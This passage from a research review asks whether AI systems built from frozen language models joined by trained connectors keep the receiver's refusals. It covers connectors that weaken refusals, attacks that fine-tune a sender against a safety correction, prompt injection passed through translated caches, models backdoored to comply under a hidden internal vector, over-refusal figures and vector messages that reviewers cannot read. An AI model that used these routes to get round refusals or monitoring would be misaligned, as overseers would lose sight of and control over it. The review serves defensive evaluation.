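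Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built something close to this. They inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after roughly every hundred words of the pretraining text, and continued this in later training. The resulting model judges a request before answering and judges its own answer as it writes. When the researchers started a harmful answer for it, it was more likely to stop than SafeLM or a model with ordinary safety training. Teaching the verdicts from pretraining onwards caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% when they were taught only afterwards. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) offers some further support, finding that models with the fullest set of safety pretraining measures kept more of their refusals after an edit designed to suppress them.

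A connector might still defeat this design without changing the weights. The receiver has to write the verdicts as text, and a connector trained on answers without verdicts could teach the system to leave them out. The projector attached to GLM-5.2 had a similar effect on that model's reasoning.

The opposing argument is that every disposition needs an input to trigger it, no matter when the model learned it. Tice and colleagues include this in their definition of an alignment prior as the range of behaviours a model draws on when prompted to act as a particular character. In their results, Llama-2 7B chose the misaligned action 44% of the time with bare instructions and 19% when told that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. If a sentence in the prompt can change behaviour that much, soft tokens in the same place might have as large an effect, making the model either more or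 less aligned.

The best evidence for this side comes from tests in which Li and colleagues left the weights unchanged and manipulated only the inputs or the start of the answer. SafeLM refused almost every direct request but often complied when manipulated this way. Sam and colleagues found that, with ordinary text generation, the timing of safety data made no noticeable difference to how well models resisted text optimised to get round refusals. In both cases the researchers searched for inputs that defeat refusals, whereas training a connector on mathematics involves no such search. The tests therefore show that refusals learned in pretraining depend on the input, but not how often a harmless connector would produce inputs that defeat them.

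The trading game supports the same conclusion. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which left the weights from 190 million tokens of midtraining unchanged, yet 164 examples reversed the model's choices. LoRA is only partly comparable to a connector, but this result makes it hard to argue that a disposition from before post-training is safe merely because the original weights are unchanged.

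### An experiment that would decide it

No published study appears to have tested a composed system built from safety-pretrained or alignment-pretrained models. One reason may be that few such models are available. Li and colleagues describe SafeLM as the only public safety-pretrained model. *Hyperdimensional Cross-Modal Alignment of Frozen Language and Image Models* (2026) joins an image encoder to a frozen language model that has had no instruction tuning, but its goal is to preserve capabilities. Shang and colleagues distilled SafeLM into a vision-language model. After fine-tuning on science questions, its harmful compliance rose to 8.8%, compared with 33.3% for ordinary safety tuning. However, the distillation trained the language model's weights, so this too was a test of further training.

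The missing experiment needs two receivers that differ only in their pretraining data. One could be SafeLM, and the other should be a model trained in the same way on ordinary web text, as in Maini and colleagues' comparison. The released SmolLM2 is a poor match because it is much more capable than SafeLM. Both receivers would get the same instruction and safety tuning. Each would then be joined to the same sender by a connector of the same design, trained on the same harmless task with several random seeds. The engineering looks manageable, since Kielian and colleagues have already used a frozen, instruction-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same architecture as SafeLM, in their experiments.

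The quantity of interest is how much more the connector raises compliance in one receiver than in the other. If L is the logarithm of the odds of harmful compliance, this is

D = (L_joined − L_alone)_ordinary − (L_joined − L_alone)_safety-pretrained

A clearly positive D would mean that refusals from pretraining withstand composition better than refusals added later. Comparing changes in percentage points would be misleading, because the same tenfold rise in the odds of answering a harmful request takes one receiver from 0.2% to about 2% and another from 2.6% to about 21%. With rates so low, the test would need several thousand harmful requests, or harder ones that both receivers sometimes answer.

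The connector would also have to improve both receivers' accuracy by similar amounts, because a receiver that learned nothing from it might keep its refusals only because it ignored the soft tokens. SafeLM solves only about 5% of GSM8K problems, so the experiment would probably need an easier task than competition mathematics.

For dispositions other than refusal, the models that Tice and colleagues released are better suited, because they are larger and have matched training. A builder could attach connectors to the unfiltered and aligned versions and repeat the two-choice questions. The comparison would be much stronger with a third receiver, made by training the unfiltered model on the same aligned documents only after post-training, until it too chose the misaligned action about 9% of the time. If connectors then raised that rate in the third receiver but not in the aligned version, the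 most likely reason would be the timing of the training.

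## Connectors trained to keep or restore alignment

If training a connector on one objective makes the receiver less likely to refuse, training it on another should be able to reverse the change, without retraining the frozen models or finding ones with safer pretraining. Huzaifa and colleagues tried this on connectors they had first damaged on purpose.

### Rewarding refusals

They damaged the connectors of all three of their systems in three ways, for nine cases in total. In the first, they trained the connectors on 3,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. In the second, they mixed 212 such pairs into the 1,904 mathematics examples. In the third, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded both harmful compliance and good answers to mathematics problems. Harmful compliance averaged 70.3 over the nine cases, compared with 27.9 for the original connectors, which were trained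 on mathematics alone.

The repair was another 300 steps of reinforcement learning, alternating between harmful requests and mathematics problems and again updating only the connectors. An answer to a harmful request earned

R = (S − C − J) · g

where J, from 0 to 1, is an automatic judge's score for how fully the answer carries out the request. C is 0 if the answer opens with a common refusal phrase and 1 otherwise. S is the share of letters in Latin script, which discourages garbled output, and g shrinks the reward for very short answers. A refusal of reasonable length in English therefore earns 1, full compliance earns −1, and an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies earns 0. An answer to a mathematics problem earned

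R = (3U + S) · g

where U is 1 for a correct result, 0.3 for a wrong one in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

Harmful compliance fell in all nine cases, to an average of 4.8. The table gives averages for each set of test requests.

| Test requests | Original connectors | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 35.8 | 72.6 | 6.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 27.9 | 72.4 | 8.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 30.3 | 69.0 | 3.6 |
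| AdvBench | 17.3 | 67.1 | 0.6 |

The last row is weak evidence because the repair took its harmful requests from AdvBench. StrongREJECT's own evaluator supplied J, so the StrongREJECT score is close to the quantity that training reduced. JailbreakBench reuses some AdvBench requests. HarmBench is the most independent check, and the repair still removed about nine tenths of the harmful compliance there. The worst result after the repair was 17.4 on HarmBench, in the sequential system damaged by reinforcement learning.

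With written messages, the same frozen models averaged 6.7 across the three systems, so the repaired connectors were about as safe as text. They scored 67.4% on MATH500, against 67.2% for the original connectors, and 33.6% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, against 36.4%. Nearly all of the GPQA-Diamond loss was in the two-agent system, where average accuracy fell from 35.7% to 27.9%, below the 33.7% that the system scored with written messages. The damaged connectors in that system had already averaged 29.0%, so most of the drop came from the damage, and the repair did not reverse it.

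Some of the safety gain may have come from the mathematics half of the repair. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, starting from untrained connectors, had already produced systems with harmful compliance of 5.7 to 19.6. The paper does not include a repair run without the harmful requests, which would show how much the penalty on compliance added. It also does not apply the repair to the original connectors, although a builder facing no attacker would want to do that.

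The larger gap is over-refusal, because nobody gave the repaired systems harmless requests in the format used for harmful ones. Every harmless example in the repair was a mathematics problem, which came with its own prompt. A system that refused everything under the prompt for harmful requests would therefore have scored perfectly in training and in all four safety tests. The GPQA-Diamond scores show that the repaired systems don't refuse everything except mathematics, but those questions also came with the mathematics prompt.

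### Copying the receiver's native replies

Baser and colleagues chose a different target for their systems, in which the receiver gets the prompt only as a translated KV cache. Their correction, HandoffGuard, learns to make the receiver reply as it would have replied natively, whether that reply is a refusal or an answer. It edits each translated key k and value v before the receiver uses them:

[k; v] ← [k; v] + r · U · GELU(D[k/‖k‖; v/‖v‖])

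The trained matrix D compresses the key and value at each layer to 64 numbers, GELU is a fixed nonlinear function, and the trained matrix U expands the result to full size. The factor r scales the edit to match the size of the token's entry. U starts at zero, so an untrained correction changes nothing. For the 14-billion-weight Ministral receiver, the correction has about 10 million weights, whereas the connector has about a billion. On long prompts, the correction takes 3.6 to 8.2% of the time the receiver would need to read the prompt itself, so most of the time saving from translation remains.

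For training, the receiver first writes its native reply y to a prompt x. The correction then minimises

Σ_t D_KL( p_native(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_corrected(· | x, y_<t) )

over the first 32 tokens of that reply. The prompts were 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, 400 ordinary instructions and 200 harmless requests that sound risky. The sender alternated between the normal model and a version from which someone had removed the refusals. A stricter variant of the correction also trained against small changes to the sender's input, chosen to push the receiver towards complying.

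Baser and colleagues tested both variants on HarmBench, using the regression connector fitted on web pages. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests the receiver complied with.

| Sender and correction | Ministral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (receiver alone) | 25.0 | 18.8 | 30.0 |
| Normal sender, no correction | 35.0 | 20.4 | 14.2 |
| Normal sender, standard correction | 20.4 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
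| Normal sender, strict correction | 8.8 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Sender without refusals, no correction | 57.1 | 60.4 | 51.7 |
| Sender without refusals, standard correction | 26.2 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Sender without refusals, strict correction | 9.2 | 16.2 | 14.6 |

With the standard correction, the receiver stayed within 4.5 points of its native rate even when the sender did not refuse. The Llama column shows how copying differs from rewarding refusals. Translation had lowered Llama's harmful compliance to 14.2%, and the correction raised it to 19.6%, closer to the native 30.0%. A reward for refusing would not have favored that increase. The correction also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 69.6% to 79.6%.

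The standard correction also left over-refusal roughly unchanged. The receivers refused 4.0 to 7.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 3.2 to 6.8% natively. The strict variant refused 14.0% on Llama, about twice the native rate, and refused 87.4% of harmless requests worded as role-play. Baser and colleagues recommend the standard variant by default.

They tried two simpler methods first. The first added 500 conversations with refusals to the text used to fit a Qwen connector. With a sender that had lost its refusals, this lowered harmful compliance from 51.6% to about 32% on requests where the native rate was 20.5%, so the connector still passed on some of the sender's tendency to comply. The second, another group's method called VReparo, moves the translated values towards the receiver's native ones. In one Qwen system, it lowered compliance with harmful requests worded as role-play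 from 54.7% to 27.7%, close to the native 26.4%. But with senders that had lost their refusals, compliance on HarmBench still reached 56.2% on Qwen, and in one Llama system VReparo cut GSM8K accuracy from 42.8% to 5.6%.

HandoffGuard has limits. Baser and colleagues tested it against the same altered senders that they had used in training. Its effect also depends on the connector. When they moved the strict variant unchanged to a CacheBridge connector on Qwen, harmful compliance fell only from 55.0% to 33.8%. Retraining it on that connector lowered the rate to 19.6%. They acknowledge that HandoffGuard does not stop an attacker who knows its weights and can fine-tune the sender against it. Such fine-tuning brought harmful compliance to between 73.3% and 87.5% in the three systems.

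### Undoing a measured shift

Liu and colleagues needed no training to restore refusals in vision-language models. Their method, cross-modality representation manipulation, reverses the shift that an image causes in the last input token's hidden state, and does so at every layer:

h′ = h + α(h_text − h_blank)

Here h_text is the state for the written request alone, and h_blank is the state for the same request with a meaningless image. One version computes the difference for every request, which takes considerable extra computation. Another version takes less computation because it uses one fixed direction per layer, estimated in advance from a sample of requests.

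The per-request version lowered harmful compliance to 3.2% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.8% in the 13B model and 1.5% in ShareGPT4V, compared with 31.8 to 61.5% without it. The fixed direction did almost as well, with rates between 1.9% and 5.4%. Accuracy on a set of science questions changed by at most about two points. The models began to malfunction at a strength α of 2.0.

On jailbreak prompts, the per-request correction reduced harmful compliance below the text-only rate in two of the three models. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 12.7% of these prompts as text and 4.6% when they came with an image and the correction. For ShareGPT4V the figures were 10.2% and 1.1%. If the correction only restored the models' behaviour on text, compliance should have stopped falling near the text-only rate. It therefore seems to push towards refusal in general, or to spoil some answers. Liu and colleagues did not test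 it on harmless requests that sound risky.

Reversing the shift would not make every model safer, either. When an image makes a model refuse more often, as Zhang and colleagues found with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, subtracting the image's effect weakens the refusals.

Nobody appears to have tried this between two language models. The equivalent correction would be the difference between the receiver's states in the native run and in the composed system. Where a connector translates caches, computing that difference for each request would require the receiver to read the whole prompt, which translation is meant to avoid. A fixed direction would not have to be recomputed for each request.

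### Safety modules for a single frozen model

Other researchers have trained small modules to make a single frozen model safer. These modules don't receive anything from a second model, but two of them add soft tokens to the frozen model's input, as many connectors do.

Chat models usually receive a system prompt, a set of general instructions placed before the user's request. In *Sysformer*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a small attention network to adapt the system prompt's embeddings to each request. Training makes the frozen model more likely to answer harmful requests with "I am sorry I cannot help you" and harmless ones with a normal reply. The table gives refusal rates in percent on 30 harmful and 30 harmless JailbreakBench prompts not used in training.

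| Model | Harmful, usual system prompt | Harmful, Sysformer | Harmless, usual system prompt | Harmless, Sysformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 33.3 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.0 | 90.0 | 3.3 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.3 | 100.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 90.0 | 70.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 96.7 | 30.0 | 3.3 |

Each prompt counts for 3.3 points, so only large differences mean much. In the two Llama models, which refused many harmless prompts to begin with, over-refusal nearly disappeared, while refusals of harmful prompts fell by no more than three out of 30. Zephyr and Phi, which had refused little, came to refuse more harmful prompts but also some harmless ones. The models did not refuse many more jailbreaks until Sharma and colleagues added examples of six types of jailbreak to the training data. The improvement then extended to types that the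 data did not include.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, wanted frozen models to refuse topics that they normally discuss, such as alcohol, betting and horror, for instance when the user is a child. Each topic gets its own set of two or five trained soft tokens, which a builder puts in front of the input to switch the restriction on. On requests that belong to the topic, training favours a fixed refusal. On other requests, it includes the penalty

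D_KL( p_base ‖ p_control )

which keeps the model's predictions with the tokens close to its predictions without them. With five tokens for one topic, or 20,480 trained numbers, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.8% of the requests on that topic and 4.3% of the requests that it should have answered. With tokens for four topics at once, the rates were 100% and 1.8%. Fine-tuning with LoRA gave more over-refusal, 7.3% for one topic and 6.1% for four. A written instruction achieved only 76.7% correct refusals for one topic, with 10.2% over-refusal. The tokens left accuracy on MMLU almost unchanged.

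A third design leaves the frozen model's hidden states alone as well as its weights. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attach a small side network that reads the hidden states and computes its own scores for the next token. The system then mixes the two sets of scores:

p = softmax( λ z_model + (1 − λ) z_side )

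A second side network classifies the request. If it labels the request safe, λ is 1 and the frozen model answers exactly as it would alone. With Zephyr-7B, the method lowered the StrongREJECT score by 93% and kept 98% of the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. LoRA fine-tuning made the model equally safe but kept only 90% of its MT-Bench score.

The 93% may overstate the number of refusals, because StrongREJECT gives a useless answer the same low score as a refusal. In that setting, λ was 0 for unsafe requests, so the small side network generated those answers by itself, and Krishna and colleagues found that its text deteriorated quickly when the frozen model contributed little. A version that uses a retrained copy of the model's last two layers produces better text, and it lowered the score by 83% with no visible loss on MT-Bench. Neither result includes a refusal rate for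 harmless requests that sound risky. In a composed system, the classifier might also misclassify hidden states that a connector had altered.

### Restored alignment or a new habit

These results support the defenders of freezing on one point, that the receivers kept the capacity to refuse, because changes outside their weights were enough to bring refusals back. The wording of the refusals is further evidence. Huzaifa and colleagues rewarded only a common opening phrase, a low compliance score and some length, but the published examples also give reasons that fit the request, such as that robbing a bank is a serious crime. The connector writes no words, so those reasons come from the frozen receiver.

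But being able to refuse is a small part of alignment. Peng and colleagues needed only five vectors to make a Llama model refuse questions about alcohol, which it had always answered. If the right soft tokens can make a frozen chat model refuse almost any topic, then an easy repair is poor evidence that the model's original judgement about what to refuse has returned, which favours the critics. Which requests a composed system refuses depends partly on the connector, so builders have to train the connector to refuse the right ones and check refusals again whenever it changes.

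Baser and colleagues looked for restoration inside the receiver by measuring the hidden state at the prompt's last token along the refusal direction. On their scale, 0 is the native average for harmless prompts and 1 is the native average for harmful ones. For HarmBench requests, the native value was about 0.7. A sender without refusals lowered it to between 0.20 and 0.41, and the strict correction returned it to between 0.68 and 0.76. However, this value did not always match the receiver's behavior. On Llama, the receiver refused far more harmless role-play with the strict correction than it does natively. When an attacker fine-tuned the sender against the correction, the value stayed between 0.71 and 0.81, but the receiver complied because the sender's cache made the receiver start its answer with words like "Sure, here is".

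The clearest case of a new habit concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for the model to read. Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama trained to ignore such instructions, followed 0.4% of them in one test when it read the text directly. When it received the text as a translated cache, it followed 29.6%. The standard correction reduced this to 10.0% and the strict one to zero. With the strict correction, however, the model refused 94% of the inputs that contained an attack, rather than ignoring the hidden instruction and doing what the user asked. It also refused 18% of the inputs that contained no attack. Counting only successful attacks would miss these refusals and make the recovery look complete.

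By the same reasoning, HandoffGuard's standard variant has the strongest evidence of restoring refusals of harmful requests. It came close to the native rates on both harmful and harmless prompts, and it moved Llama towards its native behaviour even where that meant more compliance. Huzaifa and colleagues' repair may have done as much, but we can't tell without results on harmless requests in the same format.

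None of these methods was designed to preserve honesty or goals. Copying native replies could preserve more than refusals, because the connector is trained to match the receiver's whole reply. But it can do so only for the kinds of prompts used in training, and Baser and colleagues chose theirs mainly to teach the difference between harmful and harmless requests. To also preserve the receiver's readiness to admit ignorance, for example, a builder would need to add questions the receiver cannot answer.

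## How to test whether a composed system has kept its alignment

Builders and critics of composed systems have mostly measured different things. Armstrong and colleagues, who claimed that alignment was preserved, measured accuracy. The researchers who measured refusals mostly looked for any significant rise in harmful compliance, without saying how large a rise would be acceptable. A test can resolve the disagreement only if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as passing.

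### A margin fixed in advance

Drug researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a new treatment is as safe as an old one. Because no trial can prove that two risks are exactly equal, they choose a margin, the largest increase in risk they would accept, and try to show that the true increase is smaller. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025 consultation draft) calls this non-inferior safety.

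The same definition works for inheritance. Let H_N be harmful compliance in the native run, H_C harmful compliance in the composed system, and Δ the margin. The system has inherited the receiver's refusals if

upper end of the 95% confidence interval for (H_C − H_N) < Δ

where the confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If the lower end lies above Δ, the system has failed to inherit them. If the interval contains Δ, the test is undecided. Under this rule nobody can pass by running a small test and finding "no significant difference", because a small test gives a wide interval.

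This version of the test limits only increases. A claim that behaviour is unchanged should pass a stricter test, in which the whole interval must lie between −Δ and +Δ. The Llama receiver whose harmful compliance fell by 15.8 points after cache translation would pass the looser test but fail the stricter one.

The agency advises basing a safety margin on how much added risk would be acceptable. It warns against choosing a margin because a trial of affordable size could meet it, or widening one because the new treatment has other advantages. By the same reasoning, halving the number of tokens does not justify a looser safety margin for a connector. A margin of three percentage points might be tolerable for a receiver that natively complies with 20% of a difficult set of requests. For one that complies with 0.2%, it would allow a sixteenfold rise, so it would make more sense to limit the ratio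 of the composed system's compliance rate to the receiver's native rate.

Researchers do not always set the margin before testing begins. *PRISM* (2026), which studies interventions on the hidden states of tool-using models, includes an analysis with a seven-point margin chosen after the results were known, and labels it exploratory. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) set a three-point margin after testing two of their nine models. Both papers disclose the timing, but a builder and a critic could avoid the problem by publishing the margin, the requests and the planned analysis before the connector is trained.

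*SafeStart* concerns single models, but its test design is useful for composed systems too. It studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, and tests whether refusals survive when an operator saves time by using fewer of them. After choosing a remedy, Potraghloo and colleagues tested it on 889 requests that they had not used to design it. Harmful compliance in three models was 0.6, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points higher than in the originals. They concluded that two of the three had passed, but that the model with the 2.6-point rise had not, because its interval extended beyond three points.

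### Six conditions

A comparison between the receiver alone and the finished system can show that refusals changed, but other conditions are needed to find out why.

| Condition | Explanation that it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | The receiver already answered these requests |
| Sender alone | The system has simply taken on the sender's refusal rate |
| Same models exchanging text | The models' roles, their prompts or a second opinion caused the change |
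| Untrained connector | Any unfamiliar vectors would have caused it |
| Trained connector | (the system under test) |
| Trained connector with an unrelated message | The effect depends on what the sender computed for this request |

Huzaifa and colleagues ran four of the six conditions on their two-agent system, leaving out the sender alone and the unrelated message. A builder who joins several models also has to say which model to use as the standard, since "the alignment of the parts" could mean the refusal rate of the receiver or of the strictest model.

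Testing with an unrelated message matters because a connector can improve the receiver's answers without conveying anything about the question. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng et al., 2026) retested the published Cache-to-Cache connector with messages taken from other questions. On ARC-Challenge, the connector raised the receiver's accuracy by 15.44 points, and all but 0.42 points of that gain remained when the message came from a different question. The gain therefore came almost entirely from the trained connector itself rather than from what the sender had worked out. If a connector like this makes the receiver refuse less often, the cause is more likely to be a constant effect of the connector than anything in the message.

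Other connectors do depend on the content of the messages. With Wu and colleagues' connector, a small receiver scored 78.04% on a revised version of MMLU with the right messages, 36.40% with mismatched ones and 37.45% alone. A wrong message can also make accuracy worse than no message. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports 72.6% accuracy on a set of science questions without messages, 80.8% with the right ones and 46.8% with messages from other questions.

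For harmful compliance H, the total effect divides into two parts:

H_matched − H_alone = (H_unrelated − H_alone) + (H_matched − H_unrelated)

The first term is an effect that does not depend on the request, the second is the effect of the message's content, and the two can cancel out. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, messages between copies of Qwen3-4B lowered accuracy on school mathematics by only 1.00 point, because a 5.17-point gain from having the right message offset most of a 6.17-point loss from having any message. A connector could similarly weaken refusals in general while the sender's detection of harm strengthened them again. Such a system would look safe, but replacing the sender with a less cautious model would expose the weakened refusals.

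The unrelated messages should come from both harmful and harmless requests. If the system complies with more harmful requests only when the messages come from other harmful requests, the connector is conveying something about harm in general.

This control does not work for systems such as those of Baser and colleagues, in which the request reaches the receiver only as a translated cache, because changing the message would also change the request. A builder can instead pass the receiver's own cache through the same software without translating it. The answers should match those from the native run, and if they don't, the software is causing the difference.

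### Making sure the test could fail

Researchers who test refusals should show that their test could have detected a difference between systems, because a request so blatant that every system refuses it can't reveal one. The European Medicines Agency expects the same of drug trials meant to show non-inferiority, since an insensitive trial can support that claim simply by making two treatments look alike.

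Potraghloo and colleagues cut the number of active subnetworks in Qwen1.5-MoE by a quarter. Harmful compliance stayed at 7.6% for plainly worded requests, but the cut raised it from 46.6% to 65.0% when the same requests came with an instruction not to refuse. A tester should therefore include requests near the point where the receiver switches from refusing to answering. It also helps to test a connector known to be bad, such as one trained on mathematics with a few harmful answers mixed in, because the test is too weak if that connector passes.

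Testers should measure ability separately from alignment. They should check that the trained connector improves performance on the task it was built for, which shows that the receiver is not ignoring it. They should also count empty and garbled answers separately from refusals. Accuracy alone would have given little warning in Qwen1.5-MoE, whose MMLU score fell by less than two points.

Over-refusal should have a margin too, measured on XSTest or similar requests in the same prompt format as the harmful ones.

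Automatic judges also need checking. For *SafeStart*, two people labelled 587 answers without knowing which version had written each one. Counting only clearly harmful answers, they found rises of 13.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.5 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, compared with 18.4 and 6.6 by the automatic judge's labels. The 2.5-point rise could have been chance. Checking by hand is practical because only the requests on which the two systems differ affect the result. Checking a small random sample of the others would show whether the judge's labels had missed any differences.

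### Counting the requests that change

Suppose that the receiver alone and the composed system each get the same 240 harmful requests, with these results:

| | System refuses | System answers |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone refuses | 150 | 30 |
| Receiver alone answers | 12 | 48 |

The receiver answered 60 requests and the system 78, so harmful compliance rose from 25% to 32.5%. The change is

(30 − 12) / 240 = 7.5 percentage points

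The 198 requests with the same outcome both times say nothing about the direction of the change. If the connector had no overall effect, each of the other 42 would be as likely to change one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12:

p = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{12} C(42, k) / 2⁴² ≈ 0.0079

where C(42, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 42. Chance would produce such a split about eight times in a thousand.

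Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.07, and a builder might wrongly report that nothing had changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend the paired test for models that developers have compressed or sped up. They calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical case.

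We judge whether the system is within its margin by the confidence interval, not the p-value. The 95% interval for the change runs from about 2.3 to 12.7 points. Because this range includes values above and below the three-point margin, the system has not passed, but we also can't yet conclude that the true rise exceeds three points.

More requests would narrow the interval. Kübler and colleagues show that when there is no true change, the variance of the measured difference is

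(share of requests that change) / (number of requests)

In the example, 17.5% of requests changed. Even if equal numbers had changed in each direction, the interval would extend 5.3 points either side of zero, so 240 requests could not have established a three-point margin. A system with no true net change would need about 1,500 requests for an 80% chance of passing, or about 440 if 5% of requests changed.

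Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping test items that are unlikely to change, which saves computing time without making a decline harder to detect. The same decline then looks larger in percentage points, so anyone who drops items has to adjust the margin.

The same system can answer a request harmlessly in one run and harmfully in the next, because small rounding differences on the hardware can change its output. When Potraghloo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite twice on 472 requests, 17 answers became harmful and 19 became harmless. Across 84 such comparisons, the net change never exceeded 2.75 points. Testers should repeat the native run several times to measure this variation before they interpret a small difference.

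Rewording requests adds less evidence than it seems to. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) groups all versions of a request when calculating confidence intervals, because they share the same content. By that reasoning, 240 requests, each worded five ways, make 240 groups, and treating them as 1,200 independent requests would make the interval too narrow.

#### What a perfect score allows

A system that answers none of 300 harmful requests may still have a failure rate of about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

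p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A service that received a million similar requests could therefore answer almost 10,000 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure, and the limit would still apply only to the kind of request tested.

### How close a refusal is to failing

Two systems can refuse the same requests even if one is easier to push into complying. In the earlier blending example, a vector unrelated to refusal lowered the receiver's component along the refusal direction from 0.60 to 0.45. The receiver would still refuse, because the threshold is 0.4, but it would have lost three quarters of its margin above that threshold. A test that only counts refusals would not detect the loss.

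Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models with this kind of hidden weakness. They trained three small chat models to go on refusing in ordinary use but comply when someone adds a particular small vector to a middle layer. To measure the weakness they introduced the Latent Vulnerability Score. For a request x, they search for a small change δ to the hidden states that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The score is

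LVS(x) = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + ξ)

where y and y′ are the answers before and after the change, S is an automatic rating of how harmless an answer is, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that a small internal change makes the answers much more harmful. The score for a whole model is the median over requests.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
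|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance in ordinary use, original model (%) | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Same, altered model (%) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Latent Vulnerability Score, original model | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Same, altered model | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Harmful compliance after a targeted internal change, original model (%) | 3 | 9 | 48 |
| Same, altered model (%) | 54 | 86 | 82 |

In ordinary use, the altered models complied with harmful requests no more often than the originals, and a classifier applied to their hidden states could not distinguish them from the originals. But their vulnerability scores were 2.5 to 3.1 times as high. Random changes of the same size produced harmful compliance of at most 12%, so the altered models were vulnerable to changes in particular directions rather than to changes in general.

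For a composed system, a tester could calculate the score with the connector running and again in the native run, using the same layer and the same limit on the size of the change. A clearly higher score with the connector running would mean that the connector had moved the receiver closer to complying, even if the receiver still refused every test request. This matters most if the builder plans to add more connectors or retrain the existing one.

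The score is close to zero for a model that already complies with harmful requests, since it has no safety left to lose, so testers have to read the score alongside the model's ordinary rate of harmful compliance. Computing the score also requires access to hidden states. Jiang and colleagues created the weakness on purpose, and they found no large weakness of this kind in the four released models with safety training that they examined. Their result shows that refusal tests can miss such a weakness, but not that connector training produces one.

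### Honesty, sycophancy and goals

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) already provides a suitable test for honesty. It obtains a model's belief about a fact with a neutral question, then asks again in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the test has more than 1,500 examples in six categories, including known facts, invented statistics and repeating an earlier falsehood.

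MASK separates honesty from accuracy, which is useful here because connectors often change what a receiver gets right. The tester has to ask the composed system both the question that elicits its belief and the one that elicits its statement. If the belief came from the receiver alone and the statement from the composed system, an honest mistake caused by the connector would count as a lie. MASK also checks that beliefs are consistent across related questions. A connector may make some beliefs inconsistent, so the tester should report how many examples remain usable.

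Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, needs a different comparison. A tester could take questions that both the receiver and the composed system answer correctly, repeat them with the user confidently proposing a wrong answer, and measure how often each system switches to that answer. A second set should have the user correct a real mistake, because a system that never changes its answer would otherwise get a perfect score.

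A tester could check stated goals with the two-choice questions of Tice and colleagues, asking each with the options in both orders. Stated goals are weak evidence on their own, as Baines and colleagues showed with their trading game, so the test should also include tasks in which the system has to act on those goals.

These tests need the same conditions, pairing and preset margins as the refusal tests. Measuring how much a message changes the receiver's predicted words takes less work, but can't replace them. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* found that some messages greatly changed the prediction of the first word without improving accuracy, while others improved accuracy but barely changed that prediction.

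### Messages that nobody can read

When models exchange text, a reviewer can read a planner's message and notice that it contains a plan for a crime. Liu considers this a major advantage of text for safety review, since vectors need extra tools to interpret. When a connector passes vectors instead, testers have to infer from the system's answers what they might have seen by reading the messages.

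Some designs leave a partial record of what the sender passes to the receiver. In *Draft-KV*, the sender writes a draft answer and the connector passes on the keys and values formed while writing it, so an operator could store the draft. Wu and colleagues also train the receiver to reproduce a text from the connector's output alone, and a tester could use a similar exercise to see what information reaches the receiver. But if the connector's output also made the receiver less likely to refuse, in a way that doesn't correspond to any words, neither the draft nor the reproduced text would show it.

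### Reading the results

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Compliance and over-refusal are within their margins, ability improves, and the deliberately bad connector fails | This connector preserved refusals for this kind of request |
| The trained connector exceeds the compliance margin, but text and the untrained connector do not | Connector training weakened refusals |
| Exchanging text exceeds the margin too | Combining these models is risky even without a connector |
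| Compliance falls and over-refusal exceeds its margin | The system refuses more in general, so it has not kept the receiver's judgement |
| Refusals are within the margins, but honesty, goals or the vulnerability score are not | The system kept its refusals but lost something else |

One clear failure would refute the claim that freezing ensures alignment, but a system that passes would not establish it, because another connector between the same models might behave differently. Someone who claims that a whole design is safe has to test versions of it that differ in several ways.

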